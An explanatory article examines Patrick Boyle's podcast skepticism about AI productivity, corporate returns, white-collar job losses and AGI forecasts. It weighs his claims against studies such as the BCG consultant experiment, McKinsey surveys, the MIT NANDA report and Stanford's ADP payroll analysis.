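# Patrick Boyle's skepticism about AI productivity, job replacement and AGI

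## Who Patrick Boyle is and what he has said about AI

Patrick Boyle is a hedge fund manager, university professor and former investment banker who presents *Patrick Boyle On Finance*, a roughly weekly show about markets, on YouTube and as a podcast. Since 2023 he has used a number of episodes to question promises by technology executives and consultants that artificial intelligence (AI) will make workers much more productive, replace a large share of office staff, and soon match people at most intellectual work. His background is in finance rather than computer science, and he argues like an investor, asking mostly who will pay for it all.

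In the notes to his podcast, *Patrick Boyle On Finance*, Boyle calls himself a "quantitative hedge fund manager", someone who uses statistical models to pick trades, but he doesn't name the fund or the university. He has written three finance books, *Statistics For The Trading Floor*, *Derivatives For The Trading Floor* and *Corporate Finance*. The podcast began in 2021 and had reached 217 episodes by September 2024. He asks his audience for donations through the membership site Patreon and runs a second YouTube channel for interviews. Most of his output is not about AI. In the first half of 2026 he covered topics including the war in Iran, New Zealand house prices and GameStop's bid for eBay.

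### The claims he doubts

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, video or code on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. These programs learn statistical patterns from a vast quantity of human writing and pictures, then produce something new that fits those patterns. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical or expected AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, which makes forecasts of its arrival hard to compare.

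"AI" covers far more than either. In August 2024 Boyle reminded listeners that it has been an academic field since 1956, that e-mail spam filters use it, and that hospitals have had computer-aided detection software since the 1980s. Quantitative funds were using it before he joined the industry. A person can therefore rely on AI every day and, without contradiction, think most forecasts of AGI are nonsense.

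Consultancies and the companies that sell AI tools promise large productivity gains, and investors are counting on those gains. In October 2025, Boyle (2025) cited an estimate by the consultancy Bain in *Is AI's Circular Financing Inflating a Bubble?* that AI companies would need $2 trillion in annual revenue to justify the planned construction of data centers. Customers would pay that much every year only if the software saved or earned them more.

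Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the most prominent source of the claim about office workers. The *This Week in Startups* podcast episode *AI could wipe out "HALF" of all entry-level white-collar jobs?* (2025) discussed his suggestion on *60 Minutes* that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years, with junior roles in consulting, law and finance highly exposed. Amodei offers this as a warning. Boyle tends to treat technology companies' warnings and sales pitches as the same kind of statement, which is an assumption listeners may not share.

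When Boyle talks about AGI, he usually has Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk in mind. In November 2025, he told viewers of *Does OpenAI expect a Government Bailout?* (Boyle, 2025) not to get angry at the idea of the government guaranteeing loans for AI chips, since both men had said that AGI would soon make money obsolete.

### The episodes, from 2023 to 2026

The March 2023 episode "Artificial Intelligence." opens in July 1958, when the *New York Times* reported on the Perceptron, a machine that the US Navy expected would soon walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. The Navy had shown reporters only a program by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt that learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The program multiplied each input by a weight and added up the results. It gave one answer if the total passed a threshold and the other if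 it didn't. After a mistake, it adjusted the weights and tried again.

The Perceptron story is a strong warning about forecasts, but the enthusiasts of 1958 arguably had the right idea, though they got the date wrong. The networks behind ChatGPT consist of enormous numbers of units that work on much the same principle, stacked in layers. Machines now talk, some of them walk, and whether any could be conscious is still disputed. A listener could fairly conclude that a demonstration with marked cards is a poor guide to when the other predicted abilities will arrive, but would be wrong to conclude that they never will.

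In "Is AI Actually Useful?", from February 2024, Boyle moved from old predictions to the practical question in the title. Then, that August, came "When AI is Just Badly Paid Humans!", about companies that advertised AI and used people. Two investment advisers had just paid $400,000 between them to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, that they had made false claims about using AI. Boyle also retold a Bloomberg story about staff at a calendar-scheduling service who spent twelve hours a day pretending to be chatbots, and a report in The Information that Amazon's cashierless shops had relied partly on more than 1,000 people in India watching camera footage. (Amazon disputed that account of what the staff did.)

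These cases show that the term AI was useful in marketing. They provide very little evidence about whether real language models are useful, and Boyle seems to accept this, since he tells his audience in the same episode that AI is "of course a real thing". He also said that no company had yet created a killer app for generative AI that people would pay for. That claim is less convincing because fourteen months later he put OpenAI's revenue at about $13 billion.

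By then Boyle had turned to finance. His 26 October 2025 episode is about circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. The chipmaker Nvidia, for example, had pledged up to $100 billion to OpenAI, a very large buyer of its chips. Boyle also touched on jobs, and outside a few occupations he saw no clear relationship in the labor data between AI use and employment. His 25 November episode followed a remark by Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, that seemed to suggest the company wanted a government "backstop". According to Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, Friar withdrew the remark as clumsily worded. Boyle spent most of the episode on how a company with OpenAI's income could have signed $1.4 trillion of commitments.

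Less than a week later, on 1 December 2025, he released "AI and the Death of the Career Ladder". In the *Patrick Boyle On Finance* episode notes, he writes that graduate unemployment is rising and that automation is "hollowing out the first rung of the corporate ladder". This is a noticeably more pessimistic view of jobs than the one he gave in October, and it suggests that he does not dismiss the threat of automation to all workers.

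None of the 25 episodes Boyle released between January and 14 June 2026 is about AI and employment. The closest is a March episode on Britain's economic troubles, which covers the falling value of a degree, but alongside British causes such as tax, housing and under-investment. He did cover AI companies selling shares. In March, Boyle (2026) complained that Musk was folding a "money-burning AI startup" into SpaceX, his rocket company, to justify a target valuation of $1.75 trillion. In May, Boyle went through SpaceX's prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, and reported that SpaceX's own engineers would not use its AI products. In June, the day after SpaceX shares began trading, Boyle (2026) noted in *What SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI's IPOs mean for investors* that Anthropic and OpenAI had also filed to go public. He also recalled what happened to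 people who bought shares in the network-equipment maker Cisco at the top of the market in 2000.

### How he argues

Boyle's basic method is to compare promises with figures. In October 2025 he compared OpenAI's $13 billion of revenue with the $2 trillion that Bain said the whole industry would need after five more years of building. He added that only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users were paying. Because the comparison sets one company's current sales against a whole industry's future needs, it shows how fast revenue has to grow, but not whether it can grow that fast. Boyle came closer to that question in November, when he passed on the view of the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong that the concern at Nvidia was whether its revenue growth could last.

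Company filings are Boyle's favorite source, because executives face legal consequences for lying in them. OpenAI was private and published no accounts, but Microsoft owned a large stake and had to record its share of OpenAI's losses in its own results, so analysts could work out the total. Boyle used this to put OpenAI's loss at roughly $11.5 billion for a single quarter. He also noticed that Nvidia had warned investors for the first time that its customers might struggle to find enough capital and electricity. For much of the rest he relies on the financial press and podcasts, so many of his figures are second-hand and worth tracing to their original sources.

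Boyle also discusses market manias. In the August 2024 episode he recalled that 147 listed companies changed their names in 1998 and 1999 to include ".com", ".net" or the word "Internet". Finance professors later found that the shares of such companies rose by an average of 53 percent in the five days after the announcement, whether or not the business had anything to do with the Internet. Boyle compared this with a count of 199 S&P 500 companies that had mentioned AI on their first-quarter earnings calls. He also remembers television adverts from 1999 for a firm that made equipment for semiconductor factories. Every possible customer already knew the firm, so he could not see the point of the adverts until he worked out that it was advertising its stock, which then fell by about 80 percent over three years. In 2025 he saw a chief executive give an interview in a T-shirt printed with his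 company's ticker symbol.

Boyle also points out where the comparison fails, and much of that episode argues against panic. Internet stocks in the late 1990s traded at about 60 times their expected earnings, against about 35 times for the leading AI companies in October 2025, and the largest of those companies were already very profitable. He said this was not the same as the telecom bubble, when firms laid fiber-optic cable that nobody ever used.

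Boyle jokes constantly, in the same flat voice he uses for figures. He compared the circular deals to an extension cord plugged into itself, and said he had tried this and it would not power his appliances. He called ChatGPT "an artificial Canadian" in response to research finding that it differed from the average person mainly in being more cooperative. The humor makes dry material bearable, but it also leads him towards the silliest examples, such as AI dog bowls and videos of SpongeBob cooking crystal meth, which are weak evidence about what the best systems can do.

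### "Anti tech and anti AI"

In the October 2025 episode, Boyle said that a number of viewers considered him "anti tech and anti AI" because he had made fun of so many Silicon Valley claims, including those about the Hyperloop, the metaverse and AI-enhanced water bottles. He replied that there are "plenty of uses for AI which don't involve generating slop". Slop is the common word for low-quality machine-made text, pictures and video.

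His main example was protein folding. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Working out a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind built an AI system that predicts the shape from the order of the molecules in the chain. They shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work with David Baker, who designs new proteins. Boyle said the AI work promises to speed up drug discovery and is already helping against cancers and other diseases, but he gave no specific examples.

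Boyle's remarks about generative AI are more telling than his praise for protein folding, which puts few office workers out of a job and isn't leading anyone to borrow hundreds of billions of dollars. In November he called the spending frenzy "a gift" to users because competition had improved the models quickly and kept their prices low. He saw no reason not to use them while they were nearly free. At the end of the October episode he said that AI "could end up boosting productivity across the economy" while the companies that build the models struggle to make money. That comes close to accepting the claim about productivity that he is known for doubting, although he says only that it could happen.

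Boyle mostly doubts the predictions people make from the fact that AI tools work. A chatbot can be useful and still lose money for the company that runs it. It can also help an accountant work faster while the employer still needs accountants. None of this establishes when AGI will arrive.

Boyle does not always separate these things. In August 2024 he sided with the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a computer could pass Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence by seeming human in conversation and still have no mind or understanding. Searle may well be right, but most people who forecast AGI use the term to describe what a machine can do, and a program without a mind or understanding could still take over the accountant's job.

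## Does faster work become company profit?

An accountant who uses a chatbot to write reports in 25 percent less time has raised productivity in only one of the four senses people give the word. This is task-level productivity, which an experimenter can measure by timing the work. Output per worker is how much the accountant gets done in a week. If reports take up a fifth of the week, the chatbot frees 5 percent of the accountant's hours, and output rises only if the accountant uses them for something useful. Enterprise return is the employer's profit or savings from AI, minus what the AI costs. National productivity is the output of a country's businesses divided by the hours worked to produce it.

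A gain can be lost at any stage between faster work and profit. Chatbots make mistakes, and an accountant who saves 5 percent of the week but spends half of that time looking for them has freed only 2.5 percent. The finished reports may then wait for a partner who reads no faster than before, because the firm bought AI for one step and left the rest of its workflow unchanged. If the office does produce more reports, it still needs clients who will pay for them, or a smaller payroll, to increase its profit. It also has to pay for the software.

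Company profit can also rise without national productivity rising, and vice versa. A firm that uses AI to write better advertisements may take customers from a rival without the country producing anything more. But if every accounting firm buys the same chatbot, competition may force them all to cut their fees, which would pass the gain to their clients.

Some of this leakage shows up in surveys. Rogelberg (2026), in *Top economist says AI just hasn’t delivered on the productivity hype*, described a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) poll of about 12,000 frontline employees, in which 42 percent said regular AI use saved them eight hours a week. Most said they had little or no guidance on what to do with the time, and half weren't spending it on more strategic work. People are not very good at estimating how much time they save, and BCG sells advice on how companies should use that time, but the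 reported saving is large, equal to a full working day each week.

### The experiment on consultants

Boyle already had good evidence in February 2024 that AI speeds up individual tasks. In his notes to "Is AI Actually Useful?", he reported that BCG consultants with ChatGPT worked 25 percent faster than colleagues without it, completed 12 percent more tasks and produced work of 40 percent higher quality. He took these numbers from a Harvard Business School working paper, whose final version is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026).

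The researchers recruited 758 consultants and had each do a task without AI as a baseline. They then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4 (the most capable model available in June 2023), or with GPT-4 after a short course in writing prompts. Performance could affect the consultants' annual bonuses, so they had reason to try.

About half of them, 385 people, had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and take it through 18 steps, from brainstorming to a press release. Those without AI finished 82 percent of the steps, compared with 91 percent for those with GPT-4 and 93 percent for those who also had the course. The consultants without AI took about 84 minutes to reach the last step, while the AI users took 61 to 65. Human graders scored the answers out of ten. The consultants without AI averaged 4.4, and the two AI groups averaged 5.7 and 5.9.

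That is an improvement in quality of about 32 percent, not 40. Boyle quoted the 40 percent figure correctly. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, gave it in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, and the estimate shrank before publication. The size of the improvement also depends on who grades the answers. When GPT-4 graded the same answers, the improvement was 17 to 19 percent. It was 12 to 14 percent when design students with experience of footwear judged only the creativity of the shoe ideas.

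The other 373 consultants got a case like those BCG uses in job interviews, and had to choose which of a fictional company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet seemed sufficient, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5 percent chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 percent of those with GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who had also taken the course. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and the consultants tended to trust it.

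Graders who didn't know the right answer also found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong. This is arguably the paper's most worrying result for an employer, because a manager who checks work by reading it will have a harder time noticing the mistakes. Checking may therefore take longer when the work is wrong.

Neither half of the experiment estimates how AI affects a consultant's whole job. The researchers tested the tasks in advance, choosing the shoe exercise because GPT-4 could do it well and designing the brand case so that GPT-4 would struggle without help. A real week contains both kinds of work in some unknown proportion. The researchers also did not measure whether BCG made more money.

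Boyle's notes also link to two tests by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. One is a benchmark of tasks, mostly programming, that Carlini had actually wanted a language model to do. The other is a quiz in which readers guess whether GPT-4 will manage a task before they see the result. Like the brand case, these tests suggest that success on one task is a poor guide to success on another that looks just as hard.

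The models in those tests are now long out of date. Fortune (2026) reported that MIT researchers estimated AI's success rate on a range of text-based tasks has risen by up to 11 percentage points a year. They expect most models to manage 80 to 95 percent of such tasks by 2029. Their standard is only "minimally sufficient" work, and they thought wide automation might still be some way off where errors have serious consequences. Programming, Carlini's main subject, has changed enough to affect what companies buy. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 32 percent of respondents' organizations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools.

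A current model would probably spot the clue that GPT-4 missed, so Boyle's examples of uneven ability are out of date. But the problem they illustrate remains, because a consultant with a better model still has to guess which of its answers need checking.

### Where "less than 15%" came from

By October 2025 Boyle was discussing companies rather than tasks. He said that most of the AI industry's revenue comes from contracts with businesses, but that few of those businesses' pilots (limited trials of an AI tool before wide use) succeed. "McKinsey puts it at less than 15%," he said, without naming a publication or explaining what counted as success.

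The nearest matches are two figures in McKinsey's *Moving past gen AI's honeymoon phase*, which are shares of companies rather than success rates for pilots. In one McKinsey survey, 15 percent of companies said that generative AI was having a meaningful impact on their earnings before interest and tax (EBIT), roughly the profit from running the business. In other McKinsey research, 11 percent of companies had adopted generative AI at scale. A company could run ten pilots, succeed with nine small ones and still fall outside both groups. If the number came from these figures, Boyle or his source turned a share of companies into a share of pilots.

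Boyle may still be roughly right despite the slip. IBM's *Why AI projects fail* cites a 2025 study of chief executives in which only 16 percent of AI initiatives had scaled across the company. That figure is close to Boyle's, and it does measure a share of projects. But a tool meant for only one department would presumably count as not having scaled, even if it helped that department.

A low success rate is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies run pilots to find out cheaply what doesn't work. McKinsey's advice in the same article was to eliminate the poor pilots and expand the best. As an investor, Boyle would judge a venture capital fund by what its whole portfolio earned, not by the proportion of its start-ups that failed. A count of failed pilots doesn't measure what a company earned from all its pilots together.

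### The 95 percent report

In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on *The GenAI Divide*, a study from MIT's NANDA group. According to the story, about 5 percent of AI pilot programs had achieved rapid revenue growth, and the vast majority had produced little or no measurable effect on profit. This soon became the claim that 95 percent of corporate AI pilots fail. Boyle did not mention the claim in his October episode, so its faults don't count against what he said there. It still needs examining because it is probably the most widely quoted evidence for the kind of doubt he expressed.

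In February 2026 the podcast host Robert Wiblin (2026) criticized the report. He pointed out that the 5 percent was a share of all the organizations surveyed, and 80 percent of those had never piloted a custom AI tool. Of the 20 percent that had, about a quarter went on to use one successfully. A tool counted as a success only if it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, a demanding test for any new business software. The pilots also used models from 2024.

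Fortune had described 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, but Wiblin found only 52 interviews and 153 survey responses in the report. He added that all four authors were developing or selling frameworks for AI agents, the technology the report recommended as the solution. That gave them a reason to find that existing tools were failing.

Wiblin's arithmetic is right, and it is a mistake to quote the 95 percent as a failure rate for pilots. But his replacement figure is hardly more reliable. If the 5 percent came from the 52 interviews, as he suspects, then about ten companies had run a pilot and two or three had succeeded. With a sample that small, the true success rate could be anything from below 10 percent to more than half. Wiblin also says that a quarter of custom projects rapidly turn a profit, but a project could meet the report's standard for success by raising productivity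 without earning anything. His conclusion that the study is too weak for anyone to learn much about AI from it is better supported.

Staff at over 90 percent of the surveyed companies regularly used tools like ChatGPT for work. The report played this down on the grounds that such tools mostly improve individual productivity rather than profit. Wiblin thinks that makes little sense, and compares it with saying that a faster van improves a driver's speed but not the delivery company's results. But a faster van helps only if the company has more parcels to deliver or can manage with fewer drivers. Wiblin's argument also depends heavily on his condition that the company be competently managed.

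### The evidence from 2026

In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 80 percent of respondents thought AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 percent attributed any of their organization's EBIT to it. About 6 percent both credited AI with at least 5 percent of EBIT and called its impact significant. The last two shares had hardly changed in a year.

Lack of AI use is no longer much of an explanation for weak profit gains. McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* reports that in 2025, 88 percent of respondents said their organizations used AI, although only 7 percent had fully scaled it. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of organizations scaling AI rose from 38 to 44 percent. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share scaling AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, rose from 27 to 40 percent. Few employers had cut staff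 because of AI, so any extra profit had to come mainly from higher sales or non-wage savings.

The survey responses are opinions rather than audited accounts, and a manager may have no good way to tell how much of last year's profit came from a chatbot. McKinsey also earns money by helping companies close this gap. Still, a consultancy that sells AI projects has little reason to understate what those projects earn, and the survey mostly supports Boyle on enterprise returns.

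McKinsey's survey also supports Boyle's warning in October 2025 that it was not clear how long AI tools would stay free. About 20 percent of respondents now say that operating costs have limited their use of AI. Most organizations still plan to spend more on it, which suggests they are getting something for their money.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, made a similar case to Boyle's in July 2026. According to Rogelberg, Slok sees gains from AI at technology companies and hardly anywhere else, because other firms have to deal with regulation, protect their data and fit AI into existing workflows. Between early 2023 and early 2026, profit margins at the seven largest technology companies rose from around 15 percent to 25 percent, while margins at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 stayed at about 10 percent. Slok thinks the returns may come eventually, but fears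 that share prices reflect an expectation that they will come sooner.

The margins are not strong enough evidence for Slok's conclusion. If competition forces companies to pass their savings on to customers, margins can stay flat while productivity rises. Many other things also affect margins, including wages and interest rates. Still, the figures make it unlikely that AI has so far produced a large, general windfall for the shareholders of ordinary companies.

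National statistics should reflect gains that have gone to customers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew by 2.1 percent between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, a respectable rate and roughly the average since the late 1940s. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a rate of 3.6 percent for the latest quarter, but only 0.3 percent for manufacturing. Both rates are annualized, meaning they show how much productivity would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. The bureau did not say what caused the changes.

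Neither the 3.6 percent nor the 2.1 percent figure is enough to establish whether AI affects productivity, because quarterly figures jump around. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) also notes that productivity has grown consistently since the pandemic, which began well before companies had ChatGPT. The effect to look for is small. If AI made a quarter of the workforce 5 percent more productive over three years, it would add about 0.4 percentage points a year to national growth. That would be worth a great deal of money, but nobody could distinguish it from the ordinary noise in one year's data.

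### A lag or a failure?

The best reply to Boyle and Slok is that returns come late because companies have to reorganize first. McKinsey's rule of thumb is that for every dollar a company spends on developing a generative AI model, it needs to spend about three on training its staff and changing how they work. Because those costs come before the benefits, a project that will eventually pay off can look like a waste of money in its second year.

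Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, studied a similar case at Ricoh, a digital services company that gave AI the routine administration of insurance claims. Ricoh paid about $500,000 to outside consultants and $200,000 a month in AI fees, and for a time the work cost three times as much as it would have with employees doing it. The number of staff fell only from 44 to 39, so the monthly fees amounted to $480,000 a year for each job eliminated. But the division's productivity eventually tripled, so anyone who had called the project a failure because of its early costs would have been wrong, at least about productivity.

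Without a deadline, the lag argument can be used to excuse any result, but it does imply some predictions. If reorganizing takes time, companies that began in 2023 should by now be earning more from AI than similar companies that began in 2025. The share of firms reporting an effect on EBIT should also start to rise a year or two after the share that are scaling AI. One year of flat results is too short a test, but three or four, with AI use still spreading, would be strong evidence for Boyle's side.

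The most successful companies in McKinsey's research redesign their workflows around AI instead of adding it to the old ones, which gives the lag view some support. But well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money. A more convincing test would follow ordinary companies before and after they reorganized, and compare them with similar companies that had the same tools but kept their old workflows.

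A company can reasonably expect setup costs, such as the fees Ricoh paid its consultants, to shrink. But the monthly fees continue for as long as it uses the system, and so do the hours staff spend checking answers. McKinsey found that generative AI applications cost more to run than to build. If running costs and checking use up the gain from faster work, waiting won't produce a profit unless the tools become cheaper or more reliable.

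## Is AI replacing office workers?

In his best-known prediction about jobs, Dario Amodei told Axios that language models could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, according to the outlet's *Behind the Curtain* (October 2025). The prediction covers only junior office work, and "could" makes it a warning without a probability attached. If it has the same timetable as his unemployment forecast, one to five years, it might not come true until 2030. Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, made a broader claim in the summer of 2025, when he said that AI would replace "literally half" of white-collar jobs, without limiting this to junior staff.

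In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, forecast that AI would reach "human-level performance on most if not all professional tasks" within 12 to 18 months (quoted by Cal Newport), or by August 2027 at the latest. Angelo (2026), in *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*, turned this into a warning that white-collar workers would face widespread job displacement in the same period. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating forecasts about tasks as forecasts about jobs.

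Some executives have since softened their warnings. Newport reports that Sam Altman told a conference in Australia he was "delighted" to be wrong about a "jobs apocalypse", and that Amodei now expects AI to replace large parts of existing jobs rather than whole ones. These newer statements are no better evidence about employment than the original warnings were.

### What Boyle said

Boyle covered the subject in two sentences of his October 2025 episode. He said that the mass layoffs many people had predicted a few years earlier were not happening, and that labor data showed "no clear relationship between AI deployment and trends in employment". He made exceptions for freelance graphic designers and copywriters, whose work had declined sharply since ChatGPT appeared, and for some junior coding jobs. He didn't name a source or predict what would happen next.

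His general reading had good support. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, by researchers from the Budget Lab at Yale, reported that the shares of Americans in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. Exposure means how many of a job's tasks the software could speed up or take over. People from exposed jobs had not become a larger share of the unemployed either, although that test would probably miss a graduate who has never had an office job.

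Boyle had known of direct evidence about freelancers since at least February 2024, when he linked to *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2023) in his notes to "Is AI Actually Useful?". Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied more than 92,000 people on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers for short projects. They compared writers, proofreaders and copy-editors with freelancers in less affected occupations from January 2022 to April 2023. The two groups had followed similar trends before ChatGPT's release. Afterwards, the first group's monthly jobs fell by 2 percent relative to the second's, and their monthly earnings by 5.2 percent.

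Those losses are small in dollar terms. The average freelancer in the sample earned $171 a month on the site, so a 5.2 percent drop is about $9. Hui and colleagues also studied designers after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022, and again found declines. Even designers whose past earnings were above the median got an estimated 7 percent fewer jobs and earned an estimated 14 percent less.

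Boyle's claim of "sharp declines" therefore goes further than this paper's findings, at least for copywriters. The paper may understate the damage, because it covers only the first five months after ChatGPT's release and leaves out anyone who had closed their account by April 2023. It could also overstate the damage, because it doesn't count any work that writers found elsewhere after losing work on Upwork.

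Freelance work is a sensible place to look for early effects of AI. Clients buy one task at a time, so a client who can get a product description from a chatbot doesn't post the next job. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains that employment contracts adjust more slowly and cover a mixture of tasks, including e-mails, meetings and managing people. An employer who automates the writing still needs someone to do the rest. Freelance work therefore gives an early warning for salaried staff, but it is a poor guide to how many salaried jobs will go.

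### One job, several tasks

A hypothetical office has four junior accountants who each work 40 hours a week. Each spends 16 hours matching invoices to payments, 10 drafting reports, 8 phoning clients about missing paperwork and 6 in meetings. If AI halved the time they need for the invoices and reports, each would save 13 hours but spend 3 checking the output.

Suppose a firm has four accountants who each work 40 hours a week, and AI automates parts of some of their tasks, saving each of them 10 hours. AI has not taken over anybody's job, and every accountant still has 30 hours of work to do, including all of the phone calls. But the firm has saved 40 hours in total, so it now employs one more accountant than it needs. Amodei's softer prediction is therefore less comforting than it sounds, because if AI replaces a quarter of every job, an employer can do the same work with three-quarters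 of the staff.

The firm could keep all four accountants and look for more clients. It could also lay one off, and that person would have lost a job because of AI. It would be cheaper and less unpleasant to wait until one of them left and not advertise the post. Nobody would be fired, but a graduate who would have applied would miss the chance without knowing it.

If the software saved no time but the firm lost its largest client, it might dismiss two accountants and tell its investors that AI had made them unnecessary. A count of layoffs blamed on AI would include those two accountants but not the graduate.

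### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Payroll records are a better way to detect a fall in graduate hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which handles payroll for many US employers. The paper's main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. The paper ranks occupations by exposure to AI and divides them into fifths.

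Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. For every 100 young people in the exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end. There would have been 110 if employment there had grown as fast as in the less exposed occupations. That is a shortfall of 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025. Almost half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19 percent of the exposed jobs disappeared.

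Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10 percent. Departures of young workers fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, so the shortfall came from employers hiring fewer young people, as in the accounting office that doesn't advertise. Employment in the whole sample rose by 6 percent, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread displacement.

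One reason to think AI is the cause is that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to do a task for them. Employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it as an assistant. High interest rates, a popular alternative explanation, would not obviously produce that pattern, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Before any adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. The difference shrank to 9 points when the researchers adjusted for how many graduates each occupation employs. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Something other than AI may therefore have reduced graduates' employment.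 But if AI is especially good at the textbook knowledge that a degree provides, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and say they can't yet establish what caused the gap.

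Jed Kolko, an economist at the Peterson Institute who used to oversee the US Census Bureau, is more doubtful about such comparisons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Kolko, July 2026), he said that careful research had mostly found no meaningful difference between the workers AI is expected to affect and other workers. Some of the supposed effects began before ChatGPT. Occupations exposed to AI also differ from others in how they fared during the pandemic and how easily people can do them from home. Researchers also disagree about which occupations are exposed.

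The Stanford results hold up against some of these objections. Adjusting for remote work alone only reduces the 18-point difference to 15, and the difference appears with several measures of exposure. Kolko's general conclusion can also be true even if young workers have a real problem, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample and could do very badly for a few years without changing the total much. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

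Boyle's October 2025 statement was therefore right about the workforce as a whole but too narrow in its exceptions. The first version of the Stanford paper had come out two months earlier, and the gap persists when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so young employees other than junior coders were also in trouble. His December episode on the career ladder was closer to the evidence. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026 and notes that human resources executives see AI's effects more in hiring they avoid and roles they merge.

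### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.5 million people or more in an ordinary month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At that rate, the layoffs attributed to AI would be about a third of 1 percent of the total.

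AI looks far more important when measured against announced job cuts, which are a small part of all layoffs and come mostly from large companies. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers blamed AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, around 40 percent of that month's total. By October the number had fallen 97 percent to 1,265, the lowest of the year. AI systems did not become less capable in those five months, so the count must depend heavily on which companies are cutting staff and what reasons they choose to give.

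When companies attribute layoffs to AI, the explanation needs checking. In February 2026 Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, cut 4,000 jobs, nearly half its staff, and Dorsey said AI allowed it to do more with fewer people. Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) described suspicions that companies use AI as cover for ordinary cost-cutting. According to PBS's *The Real Reason Companies Are Shedding Workers* (2026), Block's valuation had been falling for months, and its shares jumped 20 percent after the announcement. Many technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, first blamed AI for more than 30,000 cuts and then said they were "not really AI-driven".

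Meta and Pinterest justified job cuts as a way to free money for AI. By that account, the workers lost their jobs to help pay for AI, whether or not it can do their work. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April that even where AI isn't replacing jobs, it is replacing "the money for those roles".

The 208,000 could therefore be too high, because it relies on what employers say, or far too low, because it leaves out hiring freezes and posts that companies never refill. Goldman's economists used a model to estimate the net effect, which as of June was about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in affected industries. They see losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. These overlap with Boyle's exceptions, but the losses now extend well beyond freelancers. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins,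 2026) quotes Goldman's Sarah Dong as saying that the impact has become "increasingly visible in recent months".

### Low unemployment, little hiring

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, far below the 10 to 20 percent that Amodei has warned about. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell because the labor force shrank by about 178,000. People count as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so a graduate who gives up and returns to university is no longer counted.

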